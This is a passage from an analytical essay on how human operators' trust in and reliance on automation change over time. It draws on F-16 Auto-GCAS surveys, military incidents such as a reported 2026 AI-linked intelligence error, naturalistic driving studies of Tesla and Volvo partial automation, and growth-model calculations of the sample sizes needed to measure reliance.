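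By the second year, stories of saves had spread through the squadrons. The best known involved a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, watched from another aircraft as the student's jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet, then rolled upright and climbed. O'Sullivan did not know whether the student or the software had recovered the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording, Shapiro reports. Lyons calls a student's save that was captured on video the tipping point for pilots' trust, and by the third year the recording was "kind of legendary".

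Few pilots can have had such an experience themselves. By July 2020 the system had saved ten aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). With about 600 equipped F-16s, ten saves in just under six years is roughly one per 350 aircraft-years. Most pilots' trust therefore rested partly on other people's experience. If one video persuades a whole fleet, researchers can estimate trust in the system more accurately by surveying more pilots, but they still have only one event to explain the change.

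Other factors besides stories also influenced pilots' trust. Pilots came to understand the system better, and instructors built it into the training curriculum. Pilots also practised with PARS, a related function that lets them trigger the recovery manually. In year two they complained of a new kind of nuisance activation, but overall trust still rose, and by year three a fix was on the way. Lyons plausibly names performance as the main driver in year two, but so much changed at once that the study cannot measure how much each change contributed.

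The activation rates appear to be the share of pilots who had ever experienced an activation, so they would rise even if activations never became more common. If each pilot had a 10 per cent chance of a first activation every year, the shares would be 10, 19 and 27 per cent. With only 77 pilots surveyed in year three, the observed 34 per cent is compatible with 27. However, the number of pilots who had experienced a takeover did change.

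### What the pilots' answers left out

Lyons does not report whether the same pilots answered each year. The number of respondents fell by 46 per cent, and if sceptical pilots were more likely to drop out, their absence would have raised the average, as departing users could have done in the Claude Code logs. This probably does not explain the whole rise, because pilots described in interviews how they became familiar with the system. But pilots also leave and are replaced, and new ones who learned about Auto-GCAS in training would raise the average even if no individual pilot came to trust the system more.

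The evidence on behaviour has a bigger gap. Lyons mentions units that flew with the system off in the first year, but gives no count of such flights for any year and no analysis of switch-off records. The researchers passed activation data to "various stakeholders", though Lyons notes that activations outside testing were largely unknown. Activation records would not have been enough anyway, because a squadron with no activations may have flown very safely or may have turned the system off.

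Even a complete record of switch-offs would be hard to interpret without the type of mission. Some pilots turned the system off for formation flights, where a sudden 5 G pull-up could endanger the aircraft alongside. That may be calibrated reliance, but turning it off for a night flight through mountains probably isn't.

Whether pilots began to fly closer to the ground is even harder to establish. The design assumes that pilots will fly as they did before they had the system. Lyons and colleagues warned that the chevrons might encourage riskier flying by making pilots more aware of how close the ground is. The first-year interviews suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations. By year three, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (diving at a ground target to fire at it).

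Pilots who use the chevrons to judge when to pull out of a dive might be making good use of a good instrument, or they might be misusing it in the way the designers feared. Interviews can't show which is true, but flight records might, because Auto-GCAS continuously calculates how close the aircraft is to the point of no return. Suppose the smallest margin on a typical strafing run was four seconds before squadrons adopted the chevrons and two and a half seconds a year later. Pilots would have given up more than a third of their margin, and a trust questionnaire might not have detected the change.

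The study's evidence about how pilots react to failures comes almost entirely from unnecessary takeovers, which are less dangerous than failures to act. A pilot who is unconscious when the system fails to act will probably die, so pilots rarely describe these failures to interviewers.

### The same five people for three years

According to Lyons, the researchers who studied the F-16 pilots did similar work with helicopter crews and on the F-35. But Lyons and colleagues noted in 2015 that most research on trust in automation had been done in laboratories. Ten years later, a Canadian team still described changes in trust over time as poorly studied.

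Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) followed the same people over time. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* reviews some 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023 with two test pilots and three engineers. A Canadian company was developing the aircraft, which could fly with or without a pilot aboard, for both military and civilian uses. The researchers included members of Canada's defence research agency and air force.

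They describe a pilot as intervening when a situation demands more trust than he has. During take-off, for example, the pilot held his hand over the switch that disengages the software. In level flight, trust rose slowly as the software flew more precisely than the pilot could. On the ground, a pilot sometimes took over even though nothing was wrong, because the software accelerated and braked too gently for his taste. Counting every logged switch-off as a loss of confidence in the aircraft's safety would misclassify these takeovers.

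The five participants rated their trust after the fact, while watching recordings of their own flights, and partly inferred it from when and how often the pilot had disengaged the software. These ratings can't be used to test whether trust predicts disengagement, because the disengagements helped determine them. The published trust curves cover only sample parts of flights, so they don't show whether anyone's reliance changed between 2021 and 2023.

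The recordings could still be more useful than the ratings. Counting each pilot's disengagements per flight hour, by month and phase of flight, would help track how that pilot's reliance changed. But the engineers were adjusting the software throughout, so a pilot might intervene less simply because the software had improved.

### Patriot batteries and a Chinese ship

Unlike studies, in which researchers choose the operators, incident reports cover cases that came to light because something went badly wrong.

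The standard examples are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had little time to question this before firing. The incident showed that a trained crew could fire on the basis of a system's wrong classification.

In the spring of 2026, a false report linked to AI reportedly almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship. Everything publicly known about the incident comes from CNN's report of 18 September, which relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Geo News reports that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. The longest retelling, *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026) from the Chinese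 state newspaper Global Times (环球时报), says officials found the error while re-checking the intelligence, after the military had already sent aircraft. The US government had not responded when that article appeared.

Accounts differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times says an analyst mistakenly identified it as nuclear-weapons components in a report prepared with the help of AI. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, likewise describes a false report that someone produced with AI's help. The Global Times says the chatbot made the false judgement and the analyst then made it look like a professional report. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making American forces look reckless, so its version deserves less weight where it goes beyond the others.

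Whether this was automation bias depends on what the chatbot told the analyst. She may have asked it only to tidy up a conclusion she had already reached. To find out, an investigator would need her question, the chatbot's answer and a record of what she checked before filing the report, none of which is public.

### The school in Minab

Even less is firmly known about the operators' part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which has become part of a dispute over AI targeting. US Central Command reportedly used Claude to generate targets, so it is understandable to suspect that AI helped select the school, but the use of AI in a campaign doesn't show that it selected any particular target.

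The most specific allegation about how such a strike came about is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Libnanews (2026) relays the allegation from a CNN report of 7 July, which cited three sources. According to them, the commanders approved some of the strikes anyway, including one that hit a school and killed nearly 200 children and adults. The school is presumably the one in Minab. If true, the sources' account would explain the strike without any error by an AI system.

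It would also point to a commander relying too little on a system, by overriding a database's correct warning. Critics of AI targeting have the opposite failure in mind, in which a commander relies too much on software and approves a target because it was recommended. Teaching commanders to be more sceptical of computers might reduce over-reliance but would probably make under-reliance worse. An AI tool could still have played a part, for instance by proposing a target from the same outdated record, but that would need separate evidence.

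### The missing denominator

A commander cannot use the Patriot cases or the two from 2026 to work out how often operators let errors through, because that also requires knowing how many times operators could have done so.

The same problem arose with Auto-GCAS. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme, which the Air Force had halted based on earlier crash data. He told Shapiro that the study he received "did not have denominators and was not usable". Mapes verified the accident reports and obtained the flying hours needed to turn crash counts into rates. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. His findings helped restart the programme.

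Flying hours are enough to calculate a crash rate, but measuring reliance takes more. The number of incidents that become known is

uses × share of outputs that are wrong × share of errors that operators miss × share of misses that lead to a known incident.

Outsiders usually know only about the incidents, which don't show how many errors operators catch. In the invented drone unit, 60 operators handle 720,000 cues a year, of which 720 are wrong. Suppose two of those errors end in incidents that people hear about. Operators might have caught 90 per cent of the errors and missed 72, with one in 36 of the missed errors becoming a known incident. The incident record would be the same if they had caught only half and missed 360, with one in 180 becoming known.

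Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. If a force triples its use of an AI aid, two incidents a year become six even if the operators are as careful as before. The count may also rise because journalists have become more interested in military AI, or fall because a unit has started to classify its mistakes.

Incidents also become public mostly when the operator failed. If an analyst notices that a chatbot has misidentified a ship's cargo and deletes the answer, nobody prepares to board the ship and no source contacts CNN. In nearly all publicly known cases of this kind, the operator will therefore have missed the error, even if such misses are rare in ordinary work. Publicized saves have the opposite bias. Ten saved aircraft are good evidence that Auto-GCAS prevents crashes, but the count omits unnecessary takeovers and flights with the system off.

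Judging the technology fairly also requires a comparison with people working without it. The Global Times mentions internet users who accused the American military of blaming AI for old weaknesses in its intelligence. They cited the false reports of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq and the mistaken bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan. They have a point, since analysts without chatbots also produce false reports. To know whether chatbots make such reports more or less common, we would need the rates of false reports with and without them, and neither rate is public.

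Incidents are more useful for deciding what to test. Based on the ship case, a tester could give analysts a chatbot's confident but wrong description of a cargo and see how many pass it on. A different test, based on the allegations about the school, could give a commander who is in a hurry an outdated target record that carries a clear warning.

A force would need to record the errors that people caught as well as those that got through, and the stage at which each was caught, to calculate a rate from its own work. Suppose two units each receive 720 wrong cues a year. Analysts catch 700 and reviewers catch 18 in the first unit, while analysts catch 300 and reviewers catch 418 in the second. Both units would have two incidents, but if the force moved the reviewers to other work, the first unit would let through 20 errors a year and the second 420.

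## Naturalistic studies of partly automated driving

Crash reports, like reports of military incidents, leave out the times when nothing went wrong. Driving researchers can record those times too, by putting cameras in ordinary people's cars for weeks of everyday trips. These *naturalistic* studies can show changes in behaviour that an afternoon in a laboratory can't, although most of those on automation have followed each driver for only one or two months.

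The cars in these studies have *partial automation*, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The driver's job resembles that of an analyst with a good aid, because both oversee a system that is nearly always right and have to catch its occasional errors.

### How researchers record everyday driving

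Researchers either lend drivers a car or fit equipment to the cars drivers already own. Cameras film the driver, the dashboard and the road, and other instruments record the speed and location. Trained coders then watch the video and mark events such as the driver picking up a phone or letting go of the wheel.

Naturalistic driving studies record more video than researchers can watch. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) followed 30 commuters in Utah but coded only two days a week for each, a total of 297 hours of video. To keep their expectations out of the results, the coders first covered the automation symbols on their monitors with painter's tape and marked everything else. They then removed the tape and watched the video again to record when the automation was on.

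Logging drone analysts' work would take much less labour, since the software records every click. A unit could still film a few randomly chosen shifts to see how often analysts look away while footage plays.

### A month with a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, has run several of these studies with MIT. In one, ten volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to do so.

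In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS first announced results for 20 volunteers in two models of car, reporting that the Volvo drivers' likelihood of disengagement had more than doubled over a month with Pilot Assist. IIHS then discovered errors in the coding of the Volvo footage, had all of it recoded and dropped the other car. The corrected figures for the ten Volvo drivers were higher. By the end of the month, they had become over three times as likely to be disengaged and 17 times as likely to drive with no hands on the wheel.

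The figure of 17 may still be mislabelled. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same ten drivers again and reports that, in the last two weeks, the odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. Over the month, the odds with Pilot Assist rose between nine and ten times. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 per cent of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2 per cent in the last two.

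The new analysis adds two groups to the original ten drivers (Group A), for a total of 29. Group B drove after a software update that kept the steering assistance on in places where it used to drop out. Group C drove after another update that made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on distractions that occupied their eyes or hands, such as phones and food.

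| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B, whereas group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. The software may not be the reason for this difference, because the researchers had recruited people for group C who drove more on highways and had trained them with more emphasis on the system's benefits.

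The results for groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B produced only 0.6 hours of usable footage with Pilot Assist on. They were distracted for a quarter of that time, about nine minutes, and one long episode from a single driver could account for much of it.

Hours of use may also explain why group C's results differed. The average driver in groups A and B used Pilot Assist for only 15 to 20 minutes over the whole month, while the average driver in group C used it for two hours in the first fortnight. Group C may have changed in the same way within days, too early for a comparison of fortnights to detect. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), similarly suggests that people who drive a lot where the system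 works well may become distracted sooner.

The analyst in the invented drone unit gets 250 cues in her first week. If the unit first measures her checking rate in week two, it could find the rate low but steady, and wrongly conclude that it had always been low.

Drivers also used Pilot Assist less over time, from 28 per cent of the recorded driving in the first two weeks to 16 per cent in the last two. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried the system cautiously and then stopped using it. If so, part of the rise in distraction may only reflect which drivers were still using it, and the Claude Code logs could have the same problem.

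### Learning what the sensor wants

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month and had never used partial automation before. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The car monitored their attention by checking for a slight turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light to prompt the driver to apply some. If the driver ignored these, the car added sounds, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

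The drivers set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and 98 per cent of these went no further than the first message. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

From the first week to the fourth, first-stage warnings rose by 26 per cent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated fell by 64 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before its warnings became unpleasant, so counting only the escalated warnings would wrongly suggest that they had become much more attentive. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended. In the seconds around first-stage warnings, they looked away from the road more and spent more time on things unrelated to driving.

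The rise of 26 per cent probably understates the change, because many early warnings went to drivers who were touching the wheel but not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of warnings in the first week and 43 per cent in the fourth. Applying those shares to the overall rates suggests that warnings to drivers with no hands on the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles.

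The coders looked only at the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, so the study can't show how attentive people were during the rest of a trip. It does show how an attention check can train drivers to do what satisfies it. The carmaker wants the driver to watch the road but measures force on the steering wheel. A nudge stops the warning whether or not the driver looks up, and after a few dozen warnings she has learned this and roughly how long she can wait before nudging. Nudging stops a warning many times an hour, while watching the road seldom makes a difference because the road is usually clear. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey similarly says that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do that.

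Drivers answered about 3 per cent of the warnings with another part of the body, such as a knee, instead of their hands. The first-stage warnings also drew drivers' eyes away from the road and towards the message. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before a first-stage warning and 56 per cent of the time during it.

If the drone unit's software did not accept a cue until the footage had played for five seconds, the checking rate would immediately rise to 100 per cent. A month later, an analyst might be starting the footage, glancing at her queue and clicking after 5.1 seconds. This could show in the log if her viewing times had once ranged from three seconds to 40 and now clustered just above five. She would find it harder to skip watching if she had to answer a question that required the footage, such as which way the vehicle was facing, but this would also take longer.

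Newer cars track the driver's eyes, which comes closer to measuring attention. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested such a system on 45 people in a simulator. Each person made five 25-minute drives over 9 to 13 days. The system warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any 30. Despite these warnings, the researchers found the number of critical responses alarming when the automation failed without notice.

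The rules for this check allow the same kind of learning. After one long look away, a driver could reset the warnings by looking at the road for a fifth of a second, which is hardly long enough to understand the traffic. Still, the experiment may exaggerate the danger, since the drivers couldn't get hurt, had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach, and were told to make the journey as comfortable as possible.

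### The same drivers without the automation

Cooper's commuters took part in a larger University of Utah project for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity partly funded by motoring clubs. The project's full report, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), combines the recordings of everyday driving with repeated surveys and two road tests. None of the 30 drivers had used partial automation before. They took the first road test when they received the car and the second six to eight weeks later.

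During the road tests, a device on the driver's arm buzzed every few seconds, and the driver pressed a button in response. The more attention drivers give to the driving, the longer they take to press it. The table gives the average times in milliseconds.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Straight highway, automation on | 476 | 439 |
| Straight highway, manual | 431 | 419 |
| Mountain highway, automation on | 483 | 479 |
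| Mountain highway, manual | 435 | 434 |

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on, which Strayer and colleagues attribute to closer attention to the driving. On the straight highway, the added delay shrank from 45 milliseconds in the first test to 20 in the second. On the mountain road, it barely changed. Mind-wandering could also slow responses, but recordings of the drivers' brain activity showed no difference between automated and manual driving. The recordings also showed no change between the two tests, so the only evidence that attention declined is the change in button response times. A researcher sat in the car during both tests, which may have kept drivers alert.

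If analysts behave the same way, their attention will slip first on easy footage. A test with only difficult clips could miss this, even if the unit repeated it every month.

In everyday driving, the number of warnings rose over the weeks, as it did in the Tesla study. Drivers used the automation less in bad weather, heavy traffic and roadworks, which looks like calibrated reliance.

The Utah and Volvo results conflict on whether automation causes the growing distraction. The Utah researchers told drivers not to use automation on one randomly chosen day each week. Phone use rose over the weeks on those days too, so drivers may have been getting used to the car or forgetting the cameras. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, which may alone explain its upward trend. In Volvo groups A and B, by contrast, distraction grew much more with Pilot Assist on than in manual driving.

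The two teams also used different comparisons. The Volvo researchers compared automated driving with the times when people chose to drive manually. This comparison makes automation look worse, because drivers often take over when the road is difficult and probably leave their phones alone then. Cooper and colleagues found that drivers texted more with automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not detectably more than on the days without automation.

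The day without automation is the better comparison, so the Utah result is more convincing on this point. It isn't decisive, because the drivers used five models of car and only 12 of the 30 still had data in the eighth week. The choice of road also doesn't easily explain why distraction more than tripled in two of the Volvo groups, unless those drivers became much more selective about where they used Pilot Assist.

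A military unit could copy the Utah design by switching the aid off for one shift in ten, chosen at random. If analysts also watch footage less closely on those shifts, boredom or tiredness is a more likely cause than trust in the aid. The unit would lose the aid's help on those shifts, so it might prefer to use archived footage.

In the surveys, the Utah drivers said they became more comfortable letting their minds wander as they got to know the system. But Strayer and colleagues reported that the drivers' trust in automated systems did not appear to influence their attention or their intention to use automation. This fits the weak link between trust and behaviour that Patton found. Trust in partial automation is rising among American drivers, according to survey results from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), but that alone doesn't show that they watch the road less.

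### Larger and longer records

*Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (2024), a Virginia Tech study of 47 vehicles, found no sizeable differences in behaviour when drivers used the automation. This is another reason to doubt that partial automation makes everyone inattentive, though a fleet average could hide a few drivers like the one with 12 lockouts.

The Volvo and Tesla drivers were part of a much larger MIT project, which has recorded 122 people over 511,000 miles. The project's usefulness for studying change depends mostly on how long each person takes part, and these drivers had their cars for only a month. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues wrote that the project was also following Tesla owners in their own cars for longer, to see whether behaviour settles after the first four weeks.

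Cooper and colleagues cite a 12-week study in which drivers kept the automation on for about 60 per cent of their highway driving throughout. In the Utah project, the share of driving with automation also stayed steady, while the warnings increased. A force that tracked only how often its analysts used an aid could therefore miss a fall in how carefully they supervised it.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026) presents the largest new collection, with 16,446 clips of people taking over from automation. The clips come from 364 drivers and 2,585 drives, about seven drives per driver, so they provide little evidence of how one person changes over months.

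### Inattention without a failure

The Volvo, Tesla and Utah studies measured drivers' inattention but not their response to a first serious failure, which would be very rare in a month or two of driving. A driver who looks at a sandwich for 20 seconds on an empty road has stopped supervising the car, but if the automation copes, the episode doesn't show whether she would have caught a failure.

The takeover clips come closer, because they show people stepping in. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, and calculated the *time to collision* for each, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. In 78.5 per cent of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off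 than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they took over.

A person who notices a problem therefore still needs time to correct it. Similarly, a drone analyst who rejects a wrong cue may need time to warn anyone who has already acted on it, and a log that ends when she rejects the cue won't show whether the warning arrived.

The clips have the opposite bias from incident reports. A driver who should have taken over and didn't leaves no clip, so the collection can't supply a miss rate. Many drivers also took over for routine reasons, such as to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, and the researchers had to use the video to separate these takeovers from interventions during ordinary driving. A log of military switch-offs would need to be sorted in the same way.

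Everyday driving also includes many small failures that people soon learn to expect, such as the steering assistance dropping out where the lane markings disappear. These failures may help keep drivers alert. In one of the two simulator experiments by Nkusi and colleagues, the automation sometimes reached a limit, gave four seconds' warning and switched off. The researchers conclude that these events kept trust in line with what the system could do, sustained monitoring and improved people's responses. Different people took part in each experiment, so differences between the groups could explain some of the effect. Even so, an aid that marks footage as too poor to judge may keep analysts more alert than one that gives no warning before it makes a mistake.

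### From drivers to military operators

Military operators' behavior will probably also change early. In the Tesla study, drivers had learned a good deal about the warnings by the end of the first week, and the Utah drivers texted much more after their first week. A military study should therefore start measuring on the first day and track how many times each operator has used the aid, as well as how many weeks have passed. Analysts who have to satisfy a check many times a day will probably learn its timing, as the Tesla drivers did, particularly if they have a queue to clear.

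The actual rates of distraction are much less useful. The drivers were volunteers who could stop using the automation at any time, and many used it less as the weeks went by, whereas a military analyst may be ordered to use an AI aid. Military training also lasts longer than the hour and a half that the Volvo and Tesla drivers received, and a sergeant can correct bad habits, which nobody did for drivers alone in their cars. But working in a crew can also make checking worse if each member assumes that someone else has done it.

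The driving studies could underestimate how much an analyst's checking will decline. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful because a mistake could kill them, whereas an analyst who passes on a wrong cue endangers people far away and may never hear what happened to them. But the analyst knows that a strike may follow from her work, which could make her more careful than a driver on a familiar commute, who may barely think about crashing.

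Unlike military analysts, drivers don't face an enemy who adapts to them. A driver who learns that her car struggles in roadworks can keep using that knowledge, because roadworks don't change in response to her habits. An analyst may learn over several months to check the aid's cues under trees and accept the ones on open roads. But if the enemy finds out which scenes the aid handles badly, or which ones analysts no longer check, he can disguise launchers as fuel lorries and move them along the open roads.

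## How long and how often reliance must be measured

An analyst in the drone unit makes 50 decisions a day about whether to check a cue. Researchers can therefore measure her ordinary checking every week, whereas they can measure her response to a first failure only once. They also need far fewer analysts to study ordinary checking than to study responses to a first failure, provided they follow each analyst for long enough.

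### A level, a slope and noise

Suppose an analyst checks 80 per cent of her cues in her first week, then 71, 77 and 70 per cent. She may be starting a long decline, or she may just have had two busy weeks. A *growth model* describes her record as a starting level, a steady slope and leftover noise. In the notation of Lösener and Moerbeek (2025), in *Bayesian sample size determination for longitudinal intervention studies*, her checking rate at time *T* is

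*Y* = π₀ + π₁*T* + *e*

Here π₀ is her level at the start, π₁ is the number of points she gains or loses each week, and *e* is everything else, such as the weather, the length of the queue and luck. Every operator has her own π₀ and π₁, and the model estimates the average π₁ and how widely individual values vary around it. People seem to differ in this way. *Open Questions* cites a study of chess players in which those who improved chose to use AI feedback differently from those who stagnated.

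The best line through the analyst's four weeks falls by 2.4 points a week. How far to believe it depends on the noise and on the timing of the measurements. Vidal-Piñeiro, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples*, give the formula for the error in one person's slope. Adding the true variation between people gives

variance of estimated slopes = slope variance + noise variance ÷ *S*

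*S* is the sum of the squared differences between each measurement time and the average measurement time. Four weekly measurements fall at weeks 0, 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 1.5, so *S* = 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. For 12 weekly measurements, *S* is 143.

Suppose that individual slopes have a standard deviation of 1 point a week and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of the estimated slopes is then 1 + 100 ÷ 5 = 21 with four weekly measurements and 1 + 100 ÷ 143 = 1.70 with 12. The 95 per cent interval for the slope of the analyst above, counting only noise, runs from a fall of 11 points a week to a rise of 6, so four weeks of data cannot establish whether her reliance is rising or falling.

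A force might want to compare two groups, such as crews with an old interface and crews with a new one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *D* points a week between their average slopes, it needs

*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ *D*²

If *D* is 1, the four-week study needs 15.68 × 21, or 330 operators per group, and the 12-week study needs 15.68 × 1.70, or 27.

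These figures are based on four assumptions: each operator's reliance changes at a constant rate, nobody leaves, one week's noise is unrelated to the next week's, and operators are independent of one another. If crewmates' slopes have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 38 operators instead of 27. That means 16 crews of five across the two groups, but the drone unit has 12 crews.

The noise of 10 points is also a guess. Chance alone would produce about that much if testers looked at 25 cues a week from an analyst who checks half of them. Counting all 250 cues would reduce the chance element to about 3 points, and the four-week study would then need 48 operators per group instead of 330. But a busy week affects all 250 cues, so counting more of them doesn't remove its effect. A force should therefore estimate the noise from its own logs before choosing a sample size. *Power and sample-size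 calculations for trials that compare slopes over time* describes software that does this from existing data and allows for expected dropout.

### More people, more measurements or more time

The table keeps the same assumptions and varies the schedule.

| Measurements | Time from first to last | Variance of slopes | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 weeks | 21 | 330 |
| 12 | 3 weeks | 10.4 | 164 |
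| 2 | 11 weeks | 2.65 | 42 |
| 4 | 11 weeks | 2.49 | 40 |
| 12 | 11 weeks | 1.70 | 27 |
| 26 | 25 weeks | 1.07 | 17 |

Spreading four measurements over 11 weeks instead of three cuts the required sample size from 330 to 40, while tripling the number of measurements within three weeks only halves it. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* also concludes that lengthening a study typically helps more than adding a measurement. In brain imaging, Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues found that two-year studies need about 2.7 times as many people as four-year studies, and four times as many as six-year studies.

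The benefit of measuring for longer shrinks after about three months. Most of the remaining variance comes from real differences between people, which more measurement can't remove, so only recruiting more operators makes the average more precise. A study needs at least 16 operators per group, however long it lasts.

A commander who wants to know which of his analysts are slipping needs something like six months of weekly measurements, if their true slopes typically differ by a point or so a week. Noise makes one analyst's slope uncertain by about 9 points a week either way after four weekly measurements, 1.6 points after 12 and 0.5 points after 26. It is much easier to find out whether the unit as a whole is slipping, because the average slope across all 60 operators is accurate to within about 0.3 points a week after 12 weeks, assuming crewmates' results are no more alike than those of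 other operators.

How often to measure matters mainly when measuring takes someone's time. A log records every cue, but answering a questionnaire or establishing the truth about a sample of clips interrupts work. A unit could spread this extra work by asking different analysts in different weeks. *Optimal planned missing data design for linear latent growth curve models* covers such schedules and gives an example in which four measurements over 14 years may be as informative as seven over 12 years.

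### When the change levels off

The long studies in the table look so efficient partly because the gap between the groups is assumed to keep growing, from 3 points after three weeks to 11 points after 11 weeks. The gap may level off instead. If it grows by a point a week for three weeks and then stays at 3 points, a straight line fitted to 12 weekly measurements would show a difference of only 0.2 points a week. Detecting that would take about 650 operators per group, nearly twice as many as the four-week study needs.

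Change that is fast at first is quite likely, since the drivers in the Tesla study had learned much of what their cars would tolerate within a week. Lösener and Moerbeek handle this pattern by replacing *T* in the model with its natural logarithm. For example, an analyst's checking rate might follow

*Y* = 80 − 15 × ln(week)

The operator checks 80 per cent of cues in week 1, 59 per cent in week 4, 43 per cent in week 12 and 31 per cent in week 26. A researcher who fitted a straight line to the first four weeks would find a fall of nearly 7 points a week and predict that she would stop checking by week 13. One who measured only weeks 9 to 12 would miss most of the decline and, finding a fall of 1.4 points a week, might think her habits had nearly settled.

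*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* provides limited evidence for this shape. In the experiment, 68 people rated a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error planted on the third. Their trust dropped at once and then recovered along a logarithmic curve. PNNL (2025), the American national laboratory that reported the work, says trust recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of the answers' reliability. Operators' trust should be tested for a similar curve, but the experiment is too different from six months in an operations room to assume they will show one.

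A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes. If each analyst checks 80 per cent of cues until she mostly stops, and the week she stops differs from person to person, the unit's average will decline gradually even though each analyst's checking dropped suddenly. Researchers should look at individual records before they fit any curve. They should also measure most often at the start, when the trend is most likely to bend, which they can do because the growth model doesn't require evenly spaced measurements.

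### What studies of AI users over time have found

Outside driving, few studies have lasted long enough to show a whole trajectory. Raees and Papangelis found that research on appropriate reliance has rarely examined how it develops over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that controlled studies of people using AI typically last weeks, and those it cites include one of 21 days, several of four weeks and one of 12 weeks. Some researchers treat four weeks as a minimum, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier literature for that figure, on the grounds that non-linear patterns need time to emerge. Four weeks may well be enough to detect such a pattern, but the calculations above suggest that it is a poor length for measuring a rate of change.

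Even several weeks can be too short to detect a change in reliance. In a 2024 experiment, people used AI for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. They reported growing attachment to it, but their dependency did not measurably increase. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes how the researchers followed up with the same people a year later. Emotional dependence on a chatbot differs from accepting cues about trucks, but a military study could also end before the effect it was designed to detect appears.

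The most relevant work on advice comes from Patricia Kahr's group in Eindhoven. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Kahr, Rooks and colleagues had people estimate jail terms for 20 criminal cases with an AI's help. Reliance did not decline over the 20 cases, and stated trust rose when the AI was accurate. In a later experiment from Kahr's 2025 thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks with an AI whose performance changed.

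The thesis concludes from its five studies that trust and reliance are related but develop differently. Some early experiences had a lasting effect, so people relied too much or too little for a while after the AI had changed. People also grew more tolerant of an AI's errors as they became familiar with it. An analyst's reliance on an AI in the third month may therefore depend partly on how it performed in the first week.

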